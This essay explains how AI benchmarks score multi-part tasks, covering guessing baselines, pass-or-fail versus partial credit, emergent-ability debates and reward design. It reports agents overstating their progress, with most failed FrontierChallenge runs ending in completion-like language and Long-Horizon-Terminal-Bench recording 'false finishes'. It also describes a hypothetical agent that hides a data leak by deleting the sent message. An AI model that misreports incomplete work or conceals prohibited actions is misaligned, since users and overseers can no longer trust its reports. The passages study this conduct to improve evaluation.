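Proportional credit gives the same guesser 0.5, and all-or-nothing scoring gives 1/16. The official rule is harsher than proportional credit, but the guesser still scores higher under it than the 0.25 expected on an ordinary question with four options.

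These floors change what a score means. A common correction sets guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 1:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The next table applies it to Systems A and B, supposing that their parts are true-or-false statements.

| Credit rule | Guessing floor | System A, corrected | System B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 6.3% | 68% | −7% |
| Proportional | 50.0% | 40% | 40% |
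| Pass mark of 70% | 31.3% | 56% | 71% |
| Completion bonus | 28.1% | 58% | 10% |
| Convex (Vietnam) | 30.6% | 57% | 21% |

System A's raw score is 70% under every rule, but this is much closer to the score expected from guessing under proportional credit than under all-or-nothing. A single threshold for "better than chance" would be wrong for at least four of the five rules.

The floor also depends on the kind of answer. If each of the four parts had four options instead of two, guessing would earn 25% under proportional credit, 12% under the Vietnamese rule and 0.4% under all-or-nothing. If each part asked for a number or a formula, the floor would be close to zero under any rule. The floor for a whole paper therefore varies within Vietnam's examination, from 19.75% in mathematics, which has several short-answer questions, to 27.25% in subjects such as history, which have none.

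Independent coin flips may also set the guessing baseline too low. In the Vietnamese keys, the pattern true, true, false, false is the full answer to 14.5% of the questions, compared with 6.25% if all 16 patterns were equally common. For each paper, Nguyen and colleagues picked this pattern using only the other papers' keys. It beat coin flips on 18 of 20 papers and earned between 11% and 24% of all the points. Under all-or-nothing credit, always giving this pattern would score 14.5%, more than twice the 6.25% expected from coin flips. A benchmark designer can find such patterns by scoring every possible fixed answer against the key, and can reduce their advantage by balancing the true and false statements.

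For agents, the equivalent of a guesser is a program that does nothing useful. Vrdoljak and colleagues run three submissions through each task's tests before release. The reference solution must score 1, and both the untouched project and a version with only a new comment must score 0. ARC-AGI-3 uses random play as its baseline. Its designers aimed to exclude levels that a random player beats more than once in 10,000 attempts, but tolerated some luck in the introductory levels. A random player beats the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts. That level has only 1/28 of the weight in a seven-level game, so random wins on it add at most about 0.01% to the game's average score.

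## What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

All-or-nothing credit gives a solution with nine of ten parts right the same score as a blank page. The amount of information lost depends on how many solutions are partly correct, and a simple model gives a first estimate.

### Success at every part

Suppose a system solves each of a problem's n parts with probability p, and success at one part doesn't change its chances at the others. It solves the first two parts with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole problem with probability pⁿ:

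all-solved rate = pⁿ

Its expected part score is simply p. With ten parts per problem, the two scores compare as follows.

| Part score (p) | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-solved rate (p¹⁰) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The system has to solve 93% of parts to solve half of the problems in full. Equal improvements in the part score also change the all-solved rate by very different amounts. Going from 50% to 60% of parts adds half a percentage point, while going from 80% to 90% adds 24 points. A developer who sees only the all-solved rate might conclude that the improvement from 50% to 60% achieved nothing.

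Few real tests fit this model exactly, because parts differ in difficulty and errors cluster. It predicts an all-solved rate of 24% for both System A and System B, but the actual rates are 70% and 0%. The formula is most useful as a baseline for real results.

### How much a pass or a fail tells

*Fisher information* measures how precisely a set of results can estimate an unknown quantity, here p. If a small change in p would noticeably change the chances of each result, the results carry a lot of information about p. With many problems, the variance of the best estimate of p is one divided by the total information. A score that carries half as much information per problem therefore needs twice as many problems to be equally precise.

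For a result that is either yes or no, where yes has probability q and q depends on p, the information about p is

(dq/dp)² / (q × (1 − q))

The numerator measures how strongly q responds to a change in p, and the denominator is the random variation in the result. For a single part, q is p itself, so the information is 1/(p(1 − p)). Information from independent parts adds up, so the count of correct parts carries

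n / (p(1 − p))

For the pass-or-fail result, q = pⁿ and dq/dp = n pⁿ⁻¹. Putting these into the formula gives

n² pⁿ⁻² / (1 − pⁿ)

Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the share of the information that survives when a test reports only pass or fail:

share kept = n pⁿ⁻¹ (1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ)

If a model solves each part of a ten-part problem independently with probability p, a pass-or-fail score keeps only a share of the information about p that a count of correct parts provides. That share is about 1% at p = 0.5, 12% at p = 0.7 and 59% at p = 0.9. To estimate p as precisely as a count would, a pass-or-fail test therefore needs about a hundred times as many problems at p = 0.5 and about eight times as many at p = 0.7. Less information is lost when problems have fewer parts. With four parts and p = 0.7, the share kept is 54%.

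The formula's numerator is the probability that exactly one part is wrong, and its denominator is the probability that at least one is wrong. The share kept is therefore the proportion of failed problems with only one wrong part. On a ten-part problem, pass-or-fail scoring loses little if nearly all failures have nine correct parts, but much more if they range from zero to nine. In PHYRD, the test of physics derivations, 59% of the incomplete responses missed just one part, so pass-or-fail scoring would lose relatively little there if the model held.

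The information lost in pass-or-fail scoring matters most when two systems are close in ability. Suppose two systems each take 100 problems of ten parts, and one solves 60% of parts while the other solves 70%. On average, the first solves 0.6 whole problems and the second solves 2.8, and the better system has about a 17% chance of solving no more problems than the weaker one. If the evaluator counts parts instead, the expected totals are 600 and 700, and the better system has less than a one in 100,000 chance of scoring no higher than the weaker one.

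These figures are the most favorable case for counting parts. When errors cluster, ten marks from the same problem provide less evidence than ten independent marks. For System A, which solves either all the parts of a problem or none, the count adds nothing to the pass-or-fail result.

### Chains and parts that the system never reaches

Now suppose that the parts form a chain and the system stops at its first failure. If p is the chance of solving a part after solving all the earlier ones, the all-solved rate is still pⁿ. The expected part score, however, falls from p to

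(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

Unattempted parts provide no evidence, so the expected number of attempts, (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p), replaces n in the formula for the information in the count. The table compares the two cases for ten parts.

| p | Share kept by pass or fail, independent parts | Parts attempted in a chain | Part score in a chain | Share kept by pass or fail, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2.0 | 10% | 5% |
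| 70% | 12% | 3.2 | 23% | 38% |
| 90% | 59% | 6.5 | 59% | 91% |

When the parts form a chain, pass-or-fail scoring loses a smaller share of the information because the count of parts solved contains less of it. A reader could also mistake a part score of 23% for the chance of solving a part, which is 70%. The evaluator can estimate that chance by dividing the number of parts solved by the number attempted.

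This estimate assumes that the unattempted parts are as hard as the others. It also assumes that the system stopped because it failed, but it may have run out of time.

### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

An agent can fail at many points in a long task, so long tasks are a good place to look for information that a pass-or-fail score leaves out. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. One task is to repair a program that analyzes climate data, and another is to reproduce an experiment from a published paper. Runs averaged 239 steps and 89 minutes.

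When a run ends, a program scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and the weighted average of those scores is the reward for the task. Some subtasks are pass or fail, such as whether a set of software tests succeeds. Others give partial credit for getting close to a target, such as a published measurement. Li and colleagues count a reward of at least 0.95 as a pass. The 782 runs divided as follows.

| Reward | Runs | Share |
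|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| Less than 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

A pass-or-fail score would treat the last two rows alike. There were more near-misses than passes, with 90 failed runs earning a reward of at least 0.75. Ten of the 17 models never pass when the pass mark is 1.00. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 never pass even at 0.95, but Kimi's mean reward is 0.25 and Grok's is 0.10. Kimi came close on five tasks and reached 0.94 on one.

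The rank correlation between pass rate and mean reward is 0.74. The two rankings differ partly because the pass rate is coarse. Fourteen of the 17 models passed between zero and three tasks, so many are tied. Li and colleagues conclude that graded scores are necessary to rank the models. This seems right for those fourteen, but the pass rate is enough to rank Grok 4.5, with 13 passes, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, with seven each.

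Mean reward can break a tie between models that passed the same number of tasks, but the resulting ranking may not be reliable. Among the four models that each passed only one task, mean rewards range from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2. If a model's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, its mean over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

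Li and colleagues classified 660 failed runs by how they ended. In 518 of them, or 79%, the agent was still working when the time limit expired. (Their other figures imply 732 failed runs, so the true share may differ.) The average reward of these runs was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. A low reward here may therefore reflect the time limit as much as the agent's ability.

In another 124 runs the agent stopped by itself, and 14 of these had a reward of at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call them false finishes and take them as a sign that agents overestimate how much they have completed. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They may have overlooked the same requirement, but a faulty check could produce the same pattern.

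### The October 2026 version

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed defects in the tasks and the grading software, added 31 tasks and doubled the time limit to three hours. Fifteen models, several of them newer, now passed 192 of 1,145 runs (16.8%). GPT-6 Astra did best, earning a reward of at least 0.95 on 48.1% of the 77 tasks and a perfect reward on 42.9%, with a mean reward of 0.69.

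In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and has to write one that behaves the same way in hidden cases. The average score on these tasks was 0.221 under pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 under graded scoring. Graded scoring uses six stages, so the gap depends partly on how the designers spaced them.

Graded scores also show differences between tasks that no model passes. Of the 24 such tasks, no model scored above 0.2 on nine, and at least one model scored higher on the other 15. A developer looking for tasks that the next model might solve would probably start with those 15.

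Li and colleagues also graded each run every 30 minutes, which shows how much the time limit matters. About 42% of the passes came after the first hour. Hunyuan hy4, a slow model that needs relatively few steps, ranks fourth after three hours but would have ranked ninth after one. In 65 runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 below the reward at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where an agent can undo its own progress. Grading only at the end would give partial credit for the progress that remained and miss what the agent had achieved earlier.

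### Failed research tasks

The gap is similarly wide on shorter tasks. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) wrote 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do, such as checking a table of results against experiment logs. Each task has about six tests, and the main score counts a task only if the agent passes all of them. Wang and colleagues chose this strict score partly because incomplete tests might misjudge valid work done in an unexpected way.

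They then calculated the share of individual tests passed by 20 combinations of model and agent software. According to their text, this share exceeds the strict score by 21.7 to 35.9 points, though their table includes a gap of 19.1. Qwen3-Next-80B has the largest gap, passing 75.8% of tests and 39.9% of tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple program called Mini-SWE-Agent, passes 89.7% of tests and 68.3% of tasks.

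On the tasks they failed, the agents still passed between 52% and 66% of the tests on average. Wang and colleagues describe these agents as failing on a single criterion, but each task had about six tests, so the averages imply that the agents typically missed two or three.

Two of the tasks show the same contrast as Systems A and B. Averaged over the 20 combinations, agents passed 45% of the tests on each task. On a task about detecting inflated baselines, 45% of the combinations passed every test and the rest passed none, so pass-or-fail scoring discards nothing. On a task about awareness of problems in data, only 5% passed every test, so pass-or-fail scoring discards nearly all the credit agents earned.

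Which test the agent fails can matter too. In another task, the agent reviews a paper with visibly fabricated data, in which every result has the same final digits. Claude Opus 4.7, running in the Hermes agent software, found many lesser problems but missed the fabrication. A score based on the share of tests passed would give it credit for finding the lesser problems.

### Sudden jumps in ability

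The steep rise of pⁿ is also relevant to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If such jumps are common, developers can't use the results of smaller models to predict what a larger one will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

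The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's chance p of getting each digit of a sum right improves smoothly with size. If the answer has five digits and earns credit only when all five are right, the score is roughly p⁵. As p goes from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. On a chart with few models and a small test, this looks like a sudden jump from zero. The formula assumes the digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote isn't true.

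"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether strict scoring can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same answers were scored by how many edits would make them correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. Under the strict score, a larger set of test questions showed that the smaller models performed above chance. Over 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under one of two measures. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only when the model rates the correct multiple-choice option highest.

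Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They agreed that strict scoring of long answers could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text, fell even while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered missing partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

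Later experiments looked for jumps under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on a similar Chinese test, the models scored at chance level until their average loss on training text fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they gave to the correct option followed the same pattern. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved somewhat before that point. Du and colleagues discount this because the Brier score also depends on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong options.

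Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, corrected for this by scoring only the probability of the correct option. Across 56 models, the jump disappeared on a set of Persian questions but remained on MMLU and on arithmetic. They also found that average performance stayed flat before a jump because changes on hard and easy questions offset each other. As models grew, they got worse on the hardest questions before getting better, while they improved for a while on the easiest.

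One hard question asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to overlook the word "doesn't" and gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four. An average can therefore hide opposite trends even when every question gets a continuous score. However, Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. That probably exaggerates the pattern, because it puts questions that these models got confidently wrong into the hardest group.

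### Evidence from repeated training

Most charts of ability against size show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model many times from different random starting points. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those seen in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. As size increased, more of the models landed in the upper cluster. A chart with one model per size would show a jump wherever one model landed in the lower cluster and the next size's model landed in the upper.

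The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with the highest loss on any piece of the answer. This measure is continuous, but it doesn't fully escape all-or-nothing scoring because it depends only on the worst part of the answer. Their MMLU experiment avoids this problem. They reset the final layers of a small language model 80 times with different random values and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One group of copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned to give a valid choice, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. The distribution of test loss across the copies also had two peaks.

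Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jumps can be real for individual models even while the chance of acquiring the ability rises gradually with size. Their models were small, and the language-model experiment only imitated repeated training by resetting the final layers. Testing whether the largest models behave the same way would be very expensive, because each would have to be trained many times.

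### What pⁿ explains

The formula accounts well for the arithmetic results, where an answer has several digits and the smaller models already got some of them right. It can't account for jumps on multiple-choice questions, because a question with one answer has n = 1, which makes pⁿ just p. Schaeffer and colleagues explain those jumps separately, attributing them to the threshold between the highest-rated option and the rest, but both Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo found jumps on MMLU without that threshold. The formula also doesn't explain why two copies of a model trained in the same way end up in different clusters.

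The formula pⁿ, which estimates the chance of completing all n subtasks from an average success rate of p per subtask, predicts actual success rates poorly. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 agent tasks of four lengths. Each task had three to six weighted subtasks. On the tasks that would take a person 30 to 120 minutes, the average partial-credit score was 0.61. If every task had three equally weighted subtasks, pⁿ would predict that 23% of runs succeed completely, and more subtasks would lower that prediction. In fact, 51% did.

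Khanal and colleagues used the formula differently, treating a long task as a chain of four short ones. Qwen3 30B passes 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it will pass 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of long ones. It passes only 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors that lead to further errors, but this is unlikely to be the reason. If the success rate per part stays the same, such errors cluster in fewer runs, which leaves more runs fully correct. A simpler explanation is that the parts of long tasks are harder. The factor of four is also arbitrary, and Qwen3 30B isn't typical, since the same calculation predicts too low a pass rate for eight of the ten models.

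Even where pⁿ fully explains a jump, the jump matters to anyone who needs the whole answer. A five-digit product with one wrong digit is wrong, and users benefit substantially when the share of correct answers rises from 3% with one model to 77% with the next. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about whether the jump was predictable. An evaluator who had recorded the share of correct digits would have had a good chance of predicting it, while one who had recorded only whole answers on a small test would have seen only scores near zero beforehand.

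## Where partial credit overstates success

A part score can mislead in the opposite direction from a pass-or-fail score, by giving high marks to work that nobody could use.

### Credit for easy parts

In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) asked agents 70 questions about spreadsheets and data files, such as which tenancies will change rent in the next three years. Their marking schemes contain 791 criteria. Some forbid a particular error, and others apply only if the answer mentions a particular item. An empty answer makes no errors and mentions nothing, so it meets 263 of the criteria, or 33%. This doesn't affect their results, because they count only full passes and every scheme also requires the answer to state something. An evaluator who gave partial credit using the same criteria would have to treat 33% as the baseline, like the score from guessing.

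Easy parts can also outnumber hard ones. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of tests in TACO, a collection of programming problems, by how often Qwen3-8B's programs passed them. It classed a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed. In 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy, so a program could fail every harder test and still score above 90%.

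A program can pass a high share of tests without being nearly right. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe a problem in which a program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. The product grew so large that the program eventually ran out of time, but it passed 84% of the tests. Another program used a workable method but made a logical error and passed fewer. Li and colleagues had a model sort failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those with an unproductive approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 problems, and in 116 of these a program with an unproductive approach passed more tests than any repairable one. The model compared each program with a single reference solution, so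 it may have misjudged some valid alternative methods.

Giving hard parts more weight reduces the credit earned from easy ones. Reserving half the credit for complete solutions also reduces it, and would cut the empty answer's score from 33% to about 17%. Neither change shows whether an unfinished program's method could work.

### Correct parts that don't fit together

Suppose an agent writes two functions for a route planner. One returns a distance in kilometers, and the other takes miles as input. Each function passes its own tests, but the planner gives wrong travel times. If only those tests are scored, the part score and the all-solved rate are both 100%. Strict scoring helps only if one of the scored parts tests the combined program, which is why SciCode also runs it.

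*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes 97 scientific tasks in which graders check the separate files an agent submits and whether those files agree with one another. In one task, the agent measures how quickly cells migrate into a wound in 18 microscope images and must deliver a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A plot based on outdated measurements should lose marks even if it is otherwise well made. The checks for agreement catch only the inconsistencies that the designers anticipated.

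### When the missing part matters most

Suppose a tax return has 40 lines and the preparer leaves some income off one of them. With follow-through marking, the later totals still earn credit, so the return scores 39 out of 40. But the tax due is still wrong, and the taxpayer may face a penalty. Similarly, a proof with one false step can score well when graded by the number of correct steps, even though it leaves the theorem unproved.

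*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas et al., 2026) includes a finance task with an error of this kind. The agent must say whether an investment firm has any reason not to send a new client its first reports. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It missed the $25.7 million overstatement and stated that it had found no other reason to hold them.

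The task has 20 equally weighted criteria. An agent could find the overstatement but advise releasing the reports once someone confirms that the price is in cents, without requiring a correction, and still score 19 out of 20, or 95%.

In another task, Grok 4.6 advised a furniture retailer to open a store with borrowed money. Its analysis was consistent, but it relied on forecasts that, for five stores, added returned goods and allowances to sales instead of subtracting them. When the signs are corrected, the plan exceeds the retailer's debt limit. Follow-through marking would credit most of the calculations, which is reasonable in a test of calculation but misleading in a test of financial advice.

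The most direct way to keep partial credit from overstating success is to make some parts required. *KWBench* (2026), a test of office and professional work, gives zero if the agent misses any mandatory criterion. Meeting all of them earns 0.40, and less important criteria supply the other 0.60. The argument for this rule is that good writing can't make up for a wrong discount rate in a financial model or a missed liability clause in a contract review.

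The remedy works only if the designer knows beforehand which parts are decisive, and it hides progress in the attempts that score zero.

### Professional work that must meet every criterion

Some benchmarks require every part, which avoids having to choose the decisive ones. In FrontierChallenge, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), although its average score was 87.9 out of 100. Grok 4.6 also completed 20, with an average of 86.6. The next table shows the best results in each field. The two scores in each row may come from different systems.

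| Field | Tasks | Highest all-solved rate | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 60% | 91.7 |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 38% | 93.7 |
| Life science | 10 | 20% | 76.8 |
| Materials characterization | 22 | 9% | 88.1 |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 4% | 87.6 |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 0% | 94.9 |

The field with the highest average score has no completed tasks. It has only six tasks, so one success would raise its all-solved rate to 17%, and the zero is weak evidence about the field. The judge may also contribute to the gap between the average score and the all-solved rate. It assesses some criteria three times, and a task counts as complete only if the averaged score is at least 99.9. If the judge rejects a one-point criterion in one of the three passes, the score falls to about 99.7 and the task fails.

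DAYJOB's 130 healthcare and finance tasks typically have about 50 criteria. Finley and colleagues report how the pass rate changes when agents can miss some criteria and still pass.

| Requirement | Claude Opus 5.5, healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5, finance | Median system, healthcare | Median system, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| At least 90% of criteria | 62.4% | 58.3% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

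If Claude Opus 5.5 is allowed to miss at most one criterion, it passes 37.8% of healthcare attempts and 32.9% of finance attempts. These percentages don't separate near misses that may be harmless from those that may be as serious as the uncorrected share price. Because each task has so many criteria, occasional mistakes by the judge can also lower the strict figures a great deal, as wrong answer keys do.

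On the spreadsheet questions, Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts, and the median system passed 19.3%. Many tasks ask for a complete list. In one failed attempt, Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine tenancies a user needed and no wrong ones. That list is useful to someone who knows it is incomplete, but a user who trusts it will overlook three tenancies.

Agents often don't warn that their work is incomplete. Among failed FrontierChallenge runs that used the Claude Code software, 75.5% ended with a message containing language that suggests completion, compared with 90.1% of successful runs. A common argument for partial credit is that someone else can supply the missing part, but this argument is weaker if that person must first discover that something is missing.

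The simplest safeguard is to report the share of problems solved completely beside the part score. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) reports both an average score and full passes, and doesn't count a score of 0.99 as a pass. *SQBench* (2026), a test of production work, ranks agents by strict passes and keeps its continuous score for diagnosis.

Partial credit may still rank systems roughly correctly. On the everyday tasks in EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.902 between average score and pass rate. The larger danger is that readers will take an average of 88 to mean that 88% of the work is ready to use.

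### Past achievements and the final state

Suppose an agent corrects an invoice and later overwrites it with an old copy by mistake. An evaluator who credits every checkpoint the agent ever reached will count the correction, while one who inspects the files at the end won't.

*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) compared these methods on pairs of runs that ended with the same real progress. Scoring by the best point ever reached gave one run in each pair an average of 0.252 more credit than the other on a 0-to-1 scale (95% interval 0.154 to 0.351). Scoring the final state removed this excess by design, because both runs ended with the same conditions met. Pass-or-fail scoring also removed it, but gave zero to unfinished runs that had met an average of 54% of their conditions. The comparison covers only 15 tasks in a small artificial environment, and Yang and colleagues deliberately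 looked for inflated scores. The 0.252 excess therefore shows that inflation can happen, but doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

Final-state checks are already common. *ShellBench* grades the final workspace in 86 of its 90 tasks with a model judge. These checks suit work that has to be in place when the agent stops, but they can miss harm that the agent can't reverse. If an agent e-mails private data to a stranger and then deletes its copy of the message, the final mailbox may show no trace of it. To detect prohibited actions, the evaluator needs a record of the whole run.

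Crypto Accounting Bench allows three attempts per task but, unlike the IOI, doesn't combine their results. To pass, a single attempt must earn the full score and meet every required condition.

### Training on partial credit

In the kind of reinforcement learning that these studies use, a model attempts a task several times, and the training software makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, they all get the same pass-or-fail score, and the software can't tell which to favor. Wang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of groups of attempts typically had identical scores under pass-or-fail. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues for partial credit for this reason, because partial credit can separate bad, partial and nearly complete answers early in training.

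The extra information from partial credit doesn't reliably make models better at programming. Li and colleagues trained three models on programming problems, rewarding either full success or the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final success rates were 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without. For Qwen3-4B, the success rate was lower with partial credit (44.2%) than without (46.4%). These differences are small for a test set of 403 problems, but they don't suggest a lasting benefit.

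Wang and colleagues got better results by giving less weight to tests that most programs pass and to large groups of tests with similar pass rates. They then tested Qwen3-8B on problems from the programming site Codeforces, with up to four tries per problem.

| Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| Standard pass or fail | 31.6% |
| Pass or fail, with more reward for fewer tries | 34.7% |
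| Reweighted partial credit | 37.6% |
| Reweighted partial credit plus reward for passing every test | 40.4% |

The full method beats standard pass-or-fail training by about nine points. About three come from changes to the pass-or-fail reward, so partial credit accounts for about six. *RefineRL* (2026) uses a simpler completion weight, the square of the share of tests passed before the first failure, so a solution that first fails halfway through the tests earns only a quarter of the reward.

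Training on partial credit did more damage in medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-4B was trained with points for each checklist criterion it met. Its score on checklists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not get lost in a long text. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency, and is much easier to produce.

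Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met raised the physician score to 34.9. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. But the score reached 36.3 with partial credit for each group, and 36.7 with a single overall mark for the whole checklist. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding each criterion separately, and all-or-nothing groups aren't the only remedy. All these scores remain far below the untrained model's 54.1, and a model, not physicians, judged the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that cancels the whole reward when an answer fails an essential criterion.

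*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for training Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion led to an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for partial credit based on the share of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mix of the two. Without this training, the model scored 51.4. The test required answers to meet every criterion, which favors the strict reward. Even so, partial credit did best on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 against 56.4 for the strict reward.

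Partial marks can also help select among finished attempts, as ProofGrader's did with proofs. But ProofGrader's marks could reflect how serious a gap was, which a count of passed tests can't do.

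## Estimating whole-problem success from solved parts

An evaluator who has the mark for every part can count the problems with no wrong part. The evaluator needs to estimate whole-problem success when a report gives only a part score, or when a system solves whole problems so rarely that a test of ordinary size would show no successes.

### Limits on the all-solved rate

Suppose a report gives a part score m for a test with n parts per problem. The average problem then has n(1 − m) wrong parts. Every unsolved problem has at least one, so the share of unsolved problems can't exceed n(1 − m). The all-solved rate also can't exceed the part score. Together these limits give

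1 − n(1 − m) ≤ all-solved rate ≤ m

where the lower limit is zero if the formula gives a negative number. For Systems A and B, with a part score of 70% and four parts per problem, the limits are 0% and 70%. B is at the lower limit because it has wrong parts in every problem, and A is at the upper limit because all its wrong parts fall in three problems. If problems differ in length, the lower limit still holds when n is the largest number of parts in any problem.

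| Part score | 4 parts | 10 parts | 27 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% to 90% | 0% to 90% | 0% to 90% |
| 95% | 80% to 95% | 50% to 95% | 0% to 95% |
| 99% | 96% to 99% | 90% to 99% | 73% to 99% |

When a problem has few parts and the part score is high, the limits on whole-problem success may be all a reader needs. But a system could score 95% on parts without completing a single task if each task had 27 parts, which is about the average in OSWORLD 2.0.

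### Clustering of errors

To get a single estimate instead of a range, the evaluator has to assume something about how the wrong parts are distributed across problems. The usual assumption is independence, which gives mⁿ. We can test it with Nguyen and colleagues' results on Vietnam's school-leaving exam. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly, with four statements per question, so its share of fully correct questions had to be between 70.4% and 92.6%. Under independence it would be 73.5%, but the actual share was 81.0%.

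The difference comes from *clustering of errors*, the tendency of wrong parts to fall in the same problems. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.296 wrong statements per question but failed only 19.0% of the questions. The failed questions therefore averaged 1.56 wrong statements, compared with the 1.12 expected if errors were independent.

The PHYRD physics derivations show the same tendency to different degrees. The table treats every PHYRD problem as having four parts, as most do, so its limits and predictions for PHYRD are approximate.

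| Model and test | Part score | Lower limit | Independence predicts | Actual all-solved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Vietnamese exam | 92.6% | 70.4% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, PHYRD | 88.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, PHYRD | 84.3% | 37.2% | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| GLM-5.2, PHYRD | 82.3% | 29.0% | 45.8% | 54.0% |

GLM-5.2 solved one more problem than Qwen3.7-Max despite a lower part score because its errors were more clustered. The table also shows that the independence prediction approaches the lower limit as the part score rises. This is because when errors are rare and independent, each one usually spoils a different problem.

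Errors can cluster because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a system gets each part right 90% of the time in half the problems and 50% of the time in the other half, for a part score of 70%. With four parts per problem, it solves 65.6% of the easy problems and 6.3% of the hard ones, or 35.9% overall, while 0.7⁴ gives only 24.0%. Errors also cluster when one mistake causes others, as when a solver misreads a diagram that all four parts use. Running the test several times can help distinguish these causes, because the system will tend to fail the same problems each time if difficulty is responsible.

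Differences in difficulty between the parts of one problem have the opposite effect. If a system's chances on the four parts are 95%, 95%, 70% and 20%, its part score is again 70%, but it solves only 12.6% of problems. A benchmark that ends every problem with one very hard part can therefore have an all-solved rate well below the independence prediction, as in the extreme case of System B.

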